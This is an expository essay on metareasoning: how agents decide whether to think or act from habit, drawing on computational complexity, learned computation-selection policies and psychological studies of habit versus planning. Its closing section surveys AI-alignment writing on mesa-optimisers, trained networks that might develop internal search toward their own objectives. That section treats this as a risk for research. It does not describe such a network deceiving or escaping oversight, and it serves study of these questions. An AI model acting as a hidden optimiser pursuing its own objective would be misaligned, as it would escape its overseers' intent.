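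An agent can have a good mechanism for deciding when to think without having reasoned it out, because selection or learning may have shaped it. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, build a theory of the mind around this possibility, using Russell and Devika Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality. A theorist specifies a machine with certain limits, an environment to which it has adapted, and a measure of success, then looks for the program that would do best on that machine in that environment. Lewis and colleagues stress that they use optimisation as a theorist's tool and don't attribute it to the agent, which just runs the program. If the best program deliberates after surprises and otherwise acts from habit, the agent does so without calculating whether this is a good idea. This ends the regress, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to have a program close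 to the best one.

### Why choosing what to think about is hard

Even if an agent reasons at just one higher level and stops there, this may still be too much work. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied three simple problems of this kind, which they argue most real metareasoning systems have to deal with in some form.

One problem in Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* is how to divide thinking time between tasks. In their example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its trucks' delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each city. An extra hour can change the whole plan. With five hours, the company does best to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5. With six, it should spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4. Conitzer and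 Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The difficulty disappears if each extra minute spent on a task helps no more than the minute before. The company could then always give the next minute to the city with the largest immediate saving. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms need a setup period during which nothing improves, and others stall, then start improving again when they switch to a different technique.

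Their next problem is choosing which action to evaluate. A robot can dig at one of three sites. One may hold gold worth 5, another silver worth 3 and the third copper worth 2. It can also leave the ground alone, which is worth 1. It has time to run only some of the tests for these metals. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the test is positive, the robot should test for gold next, since copper could no longer change its choice. If the test is negative, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. Working out the best first test is NP-hard, even if each site needs only one test and there are only three possible values.

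The hardest of the three is choosing questions to identify a situation. Suppose a robot has stopped at a gap in the floor, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can go down a staircase or jump a hole, but the wrong choice will destroy it, so it has to be certain before it does either. If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because that is the only test that can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening for it to land. The best first question depends on how many more can follow. In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than NP-complete problems.

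These results are about the worst cases as problems grow, and anyone can solve the small examples by hand. They also concern finding the best choice, when a fairly good one might do. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. But the results do show that an agent can't in general assume that deciding what to think about is easier than the thinking itself.

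An agent that plans faces a similar difficulty, since it must decide whether to go on planning or act. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows formally that this decision, a form of metareasoning, is in the same broad class of difficulty as the planning itself, but in practice it takes appreciably more work. The agent must then divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which is a further decision of the same kind. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) analyses that division mathematically for a large class of problems and notes that it is sometimes best to spend little or no time on metareasoning.

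### Looking one step ahead

The oldest shortcut is the myopic, or meta-greedy, approach, in which the agent evaluates each computation as if it were the last before acting. This is much easier because the agent doesn't have to consider what it might think about afterwards.

This approach can work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in a program for the board game Othello that soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. But they also showed that the assumption behind the approach is untenable in general.

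It may take several computations to change an agent's mind. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, gives the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers severe damage, so she should evacuate if the chance of severe damage is above 5%. She starts with an estimate of 10% for each city and can run simulations to refine it.

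In their model, one simulation without severe damage lowers the estimated chance of severe damage to a city to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good. A simulation with severe damage only confirms the decision to evacuate, so neither result improves the manager's decision. A manager who uses the myopic approach values the first simulation as if it were the last, so she considers it worth nothing and never runs it. But two simulations without severe damage lower the estimate to 3.3%, which makes staying better by a third of the cost of evacuating. The chance of two such results is about 86%, so the plan of running up to two simulations is worth about 0.29 times the cost of evacuating.

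Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic approach recommends a computation, the best policy would also compute something, so an agent that uses this approach may stop too early but will never continue for too long. According to Callaway and colleagues, the myopic approach is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Hay and colleagues also developed a less short-sighted method, called blinkered, that considers whole series of computations, but only about one action at a time. This avoids the manager's mistake, but it takes more work and doesn't apply directly to planning, where one fact may affect the value of many plans.

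### Learning what to think about

An agent can avoid calculating the value of a computation by learning to estimate it from experience. Callaway and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this. They observed that if more computation never makes decisions worse on average, its benefit must lie somewhere between that of taking one more step and that of learning everything. Both are much easier to calculate than the true value, so the algorithm mixes them:

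estimated VOC = w₁ × (value of one step) + w₂ × (value of knowing everything) + w₃ × (value of knowing everything relevant to this step) − w₄ × (cost of the step)

The first three weights add up to 1. The algorithm finds good weights by trying different ones on many practice problems. The agent then uses the formula to choose computations and stops when none has a positive estimated value.

Callaway and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. In one, the agent had to decide when to stop gathering evidence and make a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy, and about 20% above the myopic approach on average. They also checked which weights best matched the true values. When the penalty for thinking was low, the value of knowing everything had the most weight. When the penalty was high, the value of one step had all the weight, as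 expected when a second step isn't worth taking.

In the other tests, the agent had to choose among two to five options or plan a route through a branching tree of rewards. The scores below are average rewards minus the penalty for thinking. The planning scores are per step of the route.

| How the agent chose its computations | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
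| Blinkered method | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic approach | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| As much thinking as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy reached 99.1% of the best possible score for choosing an option and 98.4% for planning, though the researchers could work out the best possible planning score only for the two smallest sizes of tree. An agent that thought as much as possible did very badly in both tests, and in planning it would have scored much higher by acting without thinking.

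Learning alone doesn't explain the result. A general-purpose deep learning system scored only 0.58 at choosing an option after training on more than 200,000 practice problems, while the learned policy needed fewer than a fifth as many. The difference seems to come from the quantities in the formula, which the researchers worked out themselves.

They also tested whether metareasoning improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes. In the tornado example, the manager had 24 hours to decide about 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The program chose the next simulation in a few thousandths of a second. The researchers allowed 3.6 seconds to be safe, which would lose the manager at most one simulation. However long the simulations took, she made better decisions with the learned policy than by dividing them equally among the cities. But equal division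 is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out training time. Callaway and colleagues reasonably suggest that the method suits agents that repeatedly face the same sort of problem, and whose simulations take much longer than choosing between them.

A learned policy of this kind stores the answer to when to think, much as a grandmaster's intuition stores the answers to chess positions. The agent still does a little arithmetic before each computation, but it doesn't have to decide whether to do it. Russell and Wefald had already drawn attention to this sort of saving in their book. Furcy (1999), in *Do the right thing*, a summary of another of the book's chapters, reports that they insisted on the importance of compilation, which means converting deliberation into rules that an agent can apply directly.

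The method is hard to scale because the time needed to calculate the value of knowing everything grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) also observes that most recent work has used greedy or approximate solutions or kept to small problems, and it develops methods for considerably larger ones.

### Cheap triggers

An agent doesn't need to estimate the value of computation if it has a signal that tends to appear when that value is high. The theory suggests four such signals, all fairly easy to detect.

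The forager deliberates when it is surprised, because an outcome that differs from what it expected may mean its stored response is out of date. But noise also causes surprises. With the rich patch empty on 10% of visits, about two thirds of the forager's deliberations were false alarms. Surprise also can't reveal an opportunity that the agent has never tried. If a third and better patch opened up nearby, a forager that deliberated only after failures would have no reason to look for it.

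Conflict occurs when two options seem about equally good, or when two habits recommend different actions. A small amount of new information could then change the choice. But an agent that relied on conflict alone would think hard about choices that barely matter. If A is worth 10 and B is worth either 9.9 or 10.3 with equal chance, the options are nearly tied, but learning B's value before choosing gains the agent only 0.05 on average.

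High stakes make up for this weakness. If every amount in the first example were ten times larger, thinking would be worth 20 instead of 2 and would take no more effort. The patient in intensive care shows the limits of this signal, because the danger that makes a mistake serious also makes delay serious. High stakes are a good reason to think if there is time. Otherwise, a doctor may do better to follow a rule she has already prepared.

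Novelty is a useful trigger for thinking because an agent's stored responses come from situations it has met before and are less reliable in new ones. The pattern-recognisers in Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' Tileworld simulations worked out an action only when they didn't recognise the scene. But almost every situation is new in some respect, so the agent needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant differences. With a poor measure, it will either think constantly or treat a new situation as an old one.

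Each signal needs a threshold, and setting it is much like setting the jellyfish's threshold for fleeing from a touch. If failing to think is much more harmful than thinking for nothing, the best trigger is a gullible one that produces many false alarms. A low rate of false alarms is therefore not a sign of a good trigger. Combining signals can help as well, for instance by deliberating only if the options are close and the stakes are high. (Whether brains use such signals is a matter for experiments.)

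### Problems the agent has not met before

All these shortcuts depend on the agent's past. Somebody or something has to tune the trigger or the weights, and the best setting depends on which problems the agent will face. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, makes this a central objection to explaining human thought as the best use of limited resources. On the standard account, the value of a way of thinking a is its average over all the tasks t that the agent may meet:

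EU(a) = Σ P(t) × [R(a, t) − C(a, t)]

P(t) is the probability of meeting the task, R is the reward from using a in that task, and C is the cost of using a. To calculate this, the agent would need to know every task it might face and how likely each one is. People usually don't know this, and they face possibilities they have never considered, which Davis calls "unknown unknowns". Davis adds that finding the best set of mental tools is an intractable problem. If people lack the resources to solve ordinary problems exactly, supposing that they have solved this much larger one explains little.

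A trigger for deliberation that helps in one environment can hurt in another. Suppose the forager misses one meal each time it deliberates. Where the rich patch is empty on 10% of visits, deliberating after every failure gains it a net 0.7 of a meal per block. If it moves to a place where the rich patch is empty on 30% of visits, it will fail 6.7 times per block, and the visits it saves by deliberating will yield only 2.8 meals. On the same assumptions about the habit learner, deliberating after every failure will then leave it 3.9 meals worse off per block.

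One can reply that the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities. Natural selection shaped the jellyfish's threshold without the jellyfish knowing how common predators were, and Callaway and colleagues' algorithm found its weights by trial and error. Lewis and colleagues likewise expect an agent's behaviour to be optimal for the environment it adapted to, and accept that it may look poor in a different one. They cite John Anderson and Lael Schooler, who argued that forgetting is efficient because we become less likely to need a piece of information as time passes. The same forgetting looks like a failure in a memory experiment where participants have to recall every item equally often.

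This reply seems right, though limited. Davis's objection is much stronger against the claim that agents work out the best policy for themselves than against the claim that selection or learning can give them a decent one. Some evidence even suggests that a learned policy can handle modest changes. Callaway and colleagues trained the tornado policy on problems with 20 cities, and it still worked with 10 and 30. But these were problems of the same kind. The program also had an exact model of what each of its computations could do, which Callaway and colleagues list as a limitation.

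The reply also leaves open Davis's other question of how an agent develops useful ways of thinking for situations unlike any in its past. Davis points to recent models in which agents store representations that have proved useful, reuse them as starting points and change them a little at a time. Such an agent doesn't have to search the whole space of possible representations or know in advance which tasks are coming. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and it will do badly for a while whenever the world changes faster than it can adjust.

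## How do people and animals choose between habit and planning?

A rat at a lever can press it out of habit or plan by working out what pressing will bring. Psychologists use the term "arbitration" for the process that decides between the two. In three influential accounts, habit means looking up stored values and planning means searching a model of the world. The accounts disagree about whether the choice depends on how uncertain each method's estimate is, how long planning takes, or how much effort it requires.

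### Trusting the more certain estimate

According to Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, habit and planning each produce an estimate of an action's value and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. The less uncertain estimate guides the choice. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true chances of reward. If a rat knows that a lever delivers a reward half the time, it isn't uncertain about the lever's value, even though it can't predict the result of the next press.

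Planning makes better use of scarce experience. When a planning rat finds food in the tray, it immediately places a higher value on everything that leads there, whereas a rat relying on stored values updates them one step at a time, working back from the food. But planning requires searching ahead, which is prone to error, so Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some noise, while looking up a stored value adds none. Neither method's estimates ever become fully certain, because the world may change and old experience gradually stops being relevant.

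Control can pass from planning to habit during training, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that after n rewarded trials the variance of the habit estimate is 400/n + 4, and that of the planning estimate is 100/n, plus 3 for each step of search. Pressing the lever is two steps from food, so planning has a variance of 100/n + 6, which is lower than the habit's until trial 150 and higher afterwards. Reaching into the tray is only one step from food, so planning stays more certain however long the training lasts.

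Daw and colleagues' simulations behaved this way, and rats roughly do too. After long training, rats still press for unpalatable food but enter the tray less often. The evidence about the tray is weaker, because in the main experiment the difference was significant only when the analysis pooled healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions. Rats that can earn two foods by two different actions also stay sensitive to a food's value after long training. The explanation is that they have spread their experience over more actions and so know less about each. Unexpected changes in a task should therefore favour planning too, because they leave the animal with less relevant experience.

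### Is the information worth the wait?

In this model both systems evaluate every choice, so an animal saves no time by having habits. Yet rats hesitate less at junctions once they know a maze well, and people respond faster with practice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose that an animal plans only when the information is worth the delay. It evaluates action a by planning if

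VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

VPI(a) is the value of perfect information about a, τ is how long planning takes, and R̄ is the average reward the animal has been getting per unit of time. This is a version of the value of computation that counts lost time as the only drawback of planning.

An animal can calculate the value of perfect information (VPI) from its habit system, which stores a range of likely values for each action. Suppose the stored value is 10 for action A and either 6 or 12, with equal probability, for action B. Learning B's true value is then worth 1 on average. If planning takes two seconds and the animal has been earning 0.3 a second, it loses 0.6 by delaying, which is less than 1, so it should plan. If it has been earning 1 a second, it loses 2, so it should take A without planning. Animals should therefore plan less when they are earning rewards at a higher rate.

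The average reward is easy to track. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest that brains may use rough quantities like this one to avoid an infinite regress of decisions about decisions. They roughly measure the benefit of thinking by controllability, which can be the difference between the reward for the best action and the reward for a typical one.

Keramati and colleagues simulated an animal that learned to press a lever before its food became aversive. After 40 trials it was still planning, and it pressed much less as soon as the food changed. After 240 trials it continued from habit, having stopped planning at around trial 100. The two accounts agree about this case but differ when an animal has two levers to choose from:

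| Situation after long training | Less uncertain estimate wins | Information must be worth the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Either | Planning |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, different foods of clearly unequal value | Planning | Habit |

When Keramati and colleagues wrote, experimenters had tested only the situations in the first and third rows, where the accounts make the same correct prediction. The situation in the last row would be the most useful to test. On Keramati and colleagues' account, a rat has no reason to keep planning when one food is clearly better, because it doesn't need to know exactly how good that food is.

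That account assumes that planning always reveals an action's true value. A newcomer to a task has a very uncertain habit, so under the model it should plan, even though it may have no knowledge to plan with. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the problem is brief and that animals can often see how a new place is laid out before acting in it.

### Is the extra reward worth the effort?

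Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, propose that people compare what each system would earn in a task with what it costs to use. In its simplest form, a person plans if

s × (R_plan − R_habit) > effort

where s is the size of the stakes. If planning earns an extra half point and the effort is as unpleasant as losing one point, the person should rely on habit. If every point counts five times, planning gains 2.5 and becomes worthwhile. But if planning earns nothing extra, raising the stakes shouldn't matter.

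In their experiments, people were told on some trials that their earnings would be multiplied by five, and they planned more on those trials. Uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain this, because multiplying the rewards doesn't change which estimate is more certain. But the result doesn't show whether people were avoiding effort or delay, because planning is also the better choice under Keramati and colleagues' rule. On a single high-stakes trial, information is worth five times as much while the average reward hardly changes. Multiplying the rewards on every trial would be a better test. Both sides of the rule would then grow fivefold, so people who are avoiding delay should plan the same amount, while people who dislike effort should plan more.

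### The two-step task

Much of the evidence about planning in people comes from the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced. In one version, the player searches for treasure in space and starts each trial by choosing one of two spaceships. One ship flies to the red planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the purple planet. The other ship has the opposite odds. Each planet has two aliens, and the player asks one of them for treasure. Each alien has its own chance of giving some, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

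The revealing trials are those on which a ship goes to its less usual planet. Suppose that the player takes the ship that usually flies to red, lands on purple instead, and gets treasure. A habit learner becomes more likely to take the same ship again, because taking it led to treasure. A planner becomes more likely to take the other ship, because it is the better way to get back to purple. People's choices show both tendencies, and researchers summarise the mixture by a weight w, which is 0 for pure habit and 1 for pure planning:

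value of a ship = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) tested whether players with a higher w earn more. They simulated players with 11 values of w over 201 trials each, varying how fast the players learned and how randomly they chose, and repeated this with 1,000 sets of drifting rewards. Planning made almost no difference to earnings for any kind of player. Akam, Costa and Dayan had earlier reached the same conclusion by comparing the best possible habit learner with the best possible planner. Planning also made little difference to earnings in two popular variants of the task.

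Kool and colleagues found five reasons, and changed the task to remove each of them:

| Standard task | Why planning gained little | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of treasure between 25% and 75% | The aliens were too alike | A wider range of rewards |
| Slow drift | Habits could keep up | Faster drift |
| Ships reach their usual planet 70% of the time | The choice of ship mattered less | Each ship always flies to the same planet |
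| Two aliens on each planet | Both planets were likely to have a good one | One alien on each planet |
| Treasure or nothing | One result revealed little about an alien | A number of points, from −4 to 5 |

Unreliable ships reduce the benefit of choosing the right one. Suppose the best alien on purple gives treasure 70% of the time and the best on red 40%. If ships always reached their planets, choosing the right ship would raise the chance of treasure by 30 percentage points. With the standard 70/30 odds, the better ship gives a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61% and the other gives 49%, so the right choice adds only 12 points.

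Removing any one of the five obstacles barely strengthened the link between planning and reward. Removing all five made the link about 230 times as strong as in the standard task. That ratio overstates the improvement because the original link was close to zero, but the link was still far stronger than in any version with only four obstacles removed.

### What people did when planning paid

In the revised task, each ship always flies to the same planet, so planners and habit learners have to be told apart in a different way. Each trial begins with one of two pairs of ships. In both pairs, one ship flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. A planner who finds a good alien on the red planet will use that knowledge with either pair, while a habit learner has to learn about each pair separately.

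Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, gave each 125 trials of one version or the other, and analysed the results from 381 of them.

| | Standard task | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on planning, w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between w and reward | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial with pure habit | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted gain from pure planning | 0.002 | 0.67 |

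(Kool and colleagues describe the gain in the revised task as 215%, but a rise from 0.58 to 1.25 is an increase of about 115%. Percentages mean little here anyway, because players could also lose points.)

In the revised task, people who planned more earned more, and people planned more overall than in the standard task. Simulations that changed only w gave the same result, which suggests that planning itself raised earnings. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, since attentive people might both plan more and choose better in other ways. The evidence that people planned more because it raised their earnings is weaker. The revised task also had reliable ships and negative rewards, and Kool and colleagues accept that either might have prompted people to plan without weighing costs and benefits.

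In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience can teach people when planning is worthwhile. They used a task with reliable transitions and varied subtle features of the environment to make either planning or habit more useful. They conclude that the demands of the environment do guide how people choose between the two.

These findings change the interpretation of many earlier experiments, which had used the standard task to show that people rely more on habit when they are stressed, distracted by a second task or very experienced. A player who relied on habit in that task earned almost as much as one who planned, so giving up planning under pressure was reasonable rather than a failure of self-control. This also makes it less surprising that experimenters had rarely managed to make people plan more, and that offering larger rewards in the standard task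 failed to do so.

The earlier measurements are still useful for other purposes, because the task does distinguish habit from planning, and people's scores on it are related to their age, working memory and some psychiatric symptoms. Kool and colleagues suggest that players may bring expectations from ordinary life, where planning presumably helps more often. If so, the standard task measures how inclined people are to plan when they have no good reason to, and doesn't test whether they choose well between habit and planning.

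### Learning which strategy suits which problem

People choose among many strategies besides habit and planning. Computer scientists make a similar choice when they pick a sorting algorithm, because one that is fast on a nearly sorted list may be slow on a jumbled one. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that chose sorting algorithms better than existing methods did, and uses the same theory to model how people choose strategies.

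One theory is that people learn to use a problem's features to predict how well each strategy will do, then choose the strategy with the best balance of benefit and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, compared this theory with two rival models, SSL (strategy selection learning) and RELACS (reinforcement learning among cognitive strategies). In both models, people come to favour strategies that have rewarded them before.

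Researchers can tell these theories apart by mixing different kinds of problem. Suppose a quick heuristic earns 8 on problems where one cue is decisive and 2 on all others, while a slower method earns 6 on both. If every problem has a decisive cue, a person who keeps one overall score per strategy and a person who attends to each problem's features will both learn to use the heuristic. If only half the problems have a decisive cue, the heuristic averages 5, so the person who keeps overall scores will settle on the slower method and earn 6. The person who attends to features will switch between the two strategies and average 7.

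Lieder and Griffiths report that all three models can explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one kind, but that only their own can also explain how people adapt to a mixture of problems and switch strategies from one decision to the next. In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017), they extend the theory to classic findings about strategy choice and conclude that people gradually make more rational use of fallible heuristics.

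This is evidence that people learn more than which strategy usually works, and it supports the idea that learning can supply a trigger for deliberation. It is weaker evidence that people make the exact trade-off in the theory, because a person could also switch strategies successfully by memorising a few rules such as "if one cue stands out, trust it".

### How many systems are worth having?

Having more strategies lets an agent match its thinking more closely to each problem, but makes choosing among them harder. Smitha Milli, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have treated the number of decision systems as something to optimise, given how much the environment varies and how much effort choosing takes, two factors that work against each other.

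Suppose that an agent meets familiar and new problems, and a proportion q of them are new. Habit earns 10 on familiar problems and 2 on new ones. Planning earns 10 on both but uses up 3. An agent with both systems can use the right one each time, but working out which that is uses up m. The average results are

- habit only: 10 − 8q
- planning only: 7
- both: 10 − 3q − m

Having both is best if m is less than 5q and also less than 3(1 − q). With m = 1, this gives:

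| Share of new problems | Habit only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 7 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 7 | 6.3 |

Having two systems is best when the agent meets a mixture of both kinds of problem and can tell them apart with little effort. If nearly all problems are of one kind, the agent does better with only the system that suits that kind. If m is above 1.875, a single system is better than two whatever the mixture.

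A third system adds less than the second. Suppose half of the new problems need only a short plan, which uses up 1 instead of 3. When 50% of problems are new, a separate system for short plans saves an average of 0.5 per problem. If choosing among three systems uses up 2 instead of 1, the agent's average falls from 7.5 to 7, so it should keep two. A third system could be worthwhile if choosing used up less or problems varied more, but the largest savings tend to come from separating the cases that differ most.

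### Are habit and planning separate systems?

All three accounts of arbitration assume that there are two separate systems. The best evidence for this comes from brain lesions in rats. Daw and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to the value of food even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if a single mechanism controlled both habit and planning.

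Habit and planning can be distinct and still work together. Daw and colleagues note that the brain regions involved are closely interconnected, and that a planner could search a few steps ahead and then use stored values for the rest. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that habits and planned actions collaborate in a hierarchy as well as compete. A person making tea may choose the goal by planning and fill the kettle from habit, so it makes little sense to ask which one controlled the behaviour.

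Another objection is that the theory may divide behaviour into the wrong categories. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call key parts of the match between habit and model-free learning tenuous. Model-free learning depends on reward, whereas a habit in the older sense ties a response to a stimulus and might grow stronger through repetition alone. Some effective ways of choosing also fit neither category. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, studied a task much like the two patches, in which a forager chooses between two ports whose chances of reward change. They examined all 268,536 distinct programs that can perform the task with up to five internal states. Staying after a reward and switching after a failure needs two states and earns 88% of what an ideal reasoner would. Of the 4,230 programs that did better than this, only 58 worked like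 a simplified version of the ideal reasoner. An animal could use any of these programs, though the study does not show that any animal does. Still, an experimenter who fits only two models to an animal's choices cannot detect the others.

The two-step task can't settle whether habit and planning are separate systems, because researchers usually analyse it with a formula that already contains two systems. A weight of 0.48 might mean that a person blends two estimates at every choice, or that they plan on about half the trials and act from habit on the rest. Ding scanned a large number of people during the task and found both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum. This supports two kinds of computation, but not the idea that they happen in separate parts of the brain.

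Experiments with time pressure show more clearly how habit and planning interact. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes work by Hardwick and colleagues, who taught people to press a particular key for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and another for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. When people had to answer quickly, those with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did equally well. It seems that people still prepared the old response while planning the new one, and that planning suppressed the old response if there was time.

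*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* examines a habitual sequence of actions that sometimes agreed with a person's goal and sometimes conflicted with it. People had 600 milliseconds to respond. Models in which the habit grew stronger with repetition explained their choices better than models in which its strength was fixed, which fits the older idea of habit. At least half of the participants also adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it agreed with their goal. The same adjustment could appear in averages over many trials if people used either habit or planning on each trial, and used habit more often in some contexts. But the habit affected both people's initial leaning towards a response and how they processed information afterwards, which suggests that habit and planning can both influence a single choice.

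## Does training give artificial agents models and search, or a larger stock of heuristics?

People who train a neural network choose a measure of success and an algorithm that adjusts the network to score well on it, but they don't choose how the network achieves that score. A network that plays chess well might search through possible moves, or it might use a large stock of heuristics that usually produce a good one.

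*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic treatment of this question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The paper defines a mesa-optimiser as a trained network that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. "Mesa" is Greek for "below", and the training algorithm is called the base optimiser. The definition concerns what happens inside the network, so good results aren't enough to meet it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because only its designer did any searching.

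### When training would favour search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing there by searching. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this, and in 2019 the best programs for them used a search procedure that programmers had written, guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues suggest several conditions that would make a network more or less likely to develop a search of its own:

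| Condition | Effect on the chance of search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, branching tasks | Raises it | Search can find an action for a situation that never came up in training |
| Many details but a common structure | Raises it | A short search procedure can replace a long list of responses |
| People in the environment | May raise it | Machinery for predicting people's choices could also make choices |
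| Training that favours short descriptions | Raises it | Same as for common structure |
| A large network that can store intermediate results | Raises it | Search needs room and several steps |
| A penalty on running time | Lowers it | Answers worked out during training are faster |
| Search that programmers have built in | Lowers it | The network has less left to do |
| No gradual route from heuristics to search | Lowers it | Training improves a network in small steps |

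The last condition resembles the jellyfish's difficulty in evolving a sense of touch. Half a search algorithm may be useless, in which case gradient descent would not push the agent toward a complete one.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model for the first condition. They measure optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies, so ten bits pick out one policy in 1,024. Suppose that an environment has N kinds of task and each needs a completely different policy. The training process has P bits to spend. It takes f(x) of them to produce a network that can apply x bits of its own search to any task it meets. The rest go on tuning heuristics, and the N kinds of task have to share them. The power applied to each task is then

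(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. With P = 1,000 and f(x) = 5x², the results would be as follows:

| Kinds of task, N | Bits from tuning, per task | Bits from search, per task | Total | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999.95 | 0.1 | 1,000.05 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 1 | 100.5 | 100 |
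| 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 1 |

Search is hardly worth building when there is only one kind of task, but it supplies two thirds of the power when there are a hundred. This is because the network can use the same search procedure for every kind of task, while each heuristic works for only one.

The model leaves out a third possibility, which is that a network that tracks a shared hidden state may handle many tasks without searching. Real tasks usually overlap, so a heuristic tuned for one often helps with others. The plant forager, for instance, could handle 1,024 appearances by counting features. The model rules this out by assuming that every kind of task needs a completely distinct policy, and its argument depends mostly on that assumption. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the model's simplifications. They offer their conditions as hypotheses and note that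 it would be hard to tell whether any given network was searching.

### A story about how planning could grow

Even if search would help an agent, training has to be able to produce it through small changes. The alignment writer Thane Ruthenis describes how this might happen in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, with the warning "Highly speculative, much of this is probably wrong." The example is a network that learns to play platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through levels.

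At first the network has only stimulus-response rules, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. Then the character's jump height starts to vary between levels. The network learns to test its jump at the start of each level and adjust its other rules, which is easy because there is only one number to adjust. Later, abilities begin to combine. On some levels jumping also fires a shot, so the character has to avoid jumping near fragile vases. If ten abilities can combine freely, there are 1,023 possible combinations, and learning a separate adjustment for each becomes impractical.

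Ruthenis argues that the network now needs an internal standard of success to distinguish improvements to its rules from other changes. It begins by experimenting during play, but experiments can be fatal, so it would be better to test changes on an internal model of a typical level. As levels become more varied, a typical level is no longer a good enough guide, and the network starts to model the particular level it is in. It can then plan by using this model to compare sequences of actions before taking any of them.

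In the last stage, planning and the old heuristics compete for control. Ruthenis expects planning to win because it can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where heuristics fail and planning becomes even more valuable.

The early steps seem more plausible than the last. Each gives the network a small advantage over the one before, which addresses the worry about half-built search. But planning is slow, and Tomlin and colleagues showed in simulations that successful deliberators can create conditions that favour automatic agents. People also keep their habits long after learning to plan. An agent whose planner led it into unfamiliar places would presumably meet the same situations there repeatedly after a while, and stored responses would become useful again.

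*Clarifying mesa-optimization* is sceptical about the idea that a network will contain a distinct search procedure at all. It compares present networks to the grandmaster with one second to move, who has to rely on stored heuristics. Part of the argument is about space. A feed-forward network passes information through a fixed number of layers and cannot go back and repeat one. To run the same search step ten times, it would need ten copies of the machinery for that step, and it could probably use those layers better by storing heuristics. (A network that writes out its reasoning can use its layers again for each new word.)

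The essay also points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, had a rating of 3,055 without its programmed tree search, higher than the ratings of the best human players. Its network could therefore choose excellent moves without that search. The essay acknowledges that this does not show whether the network simulates moves internally.

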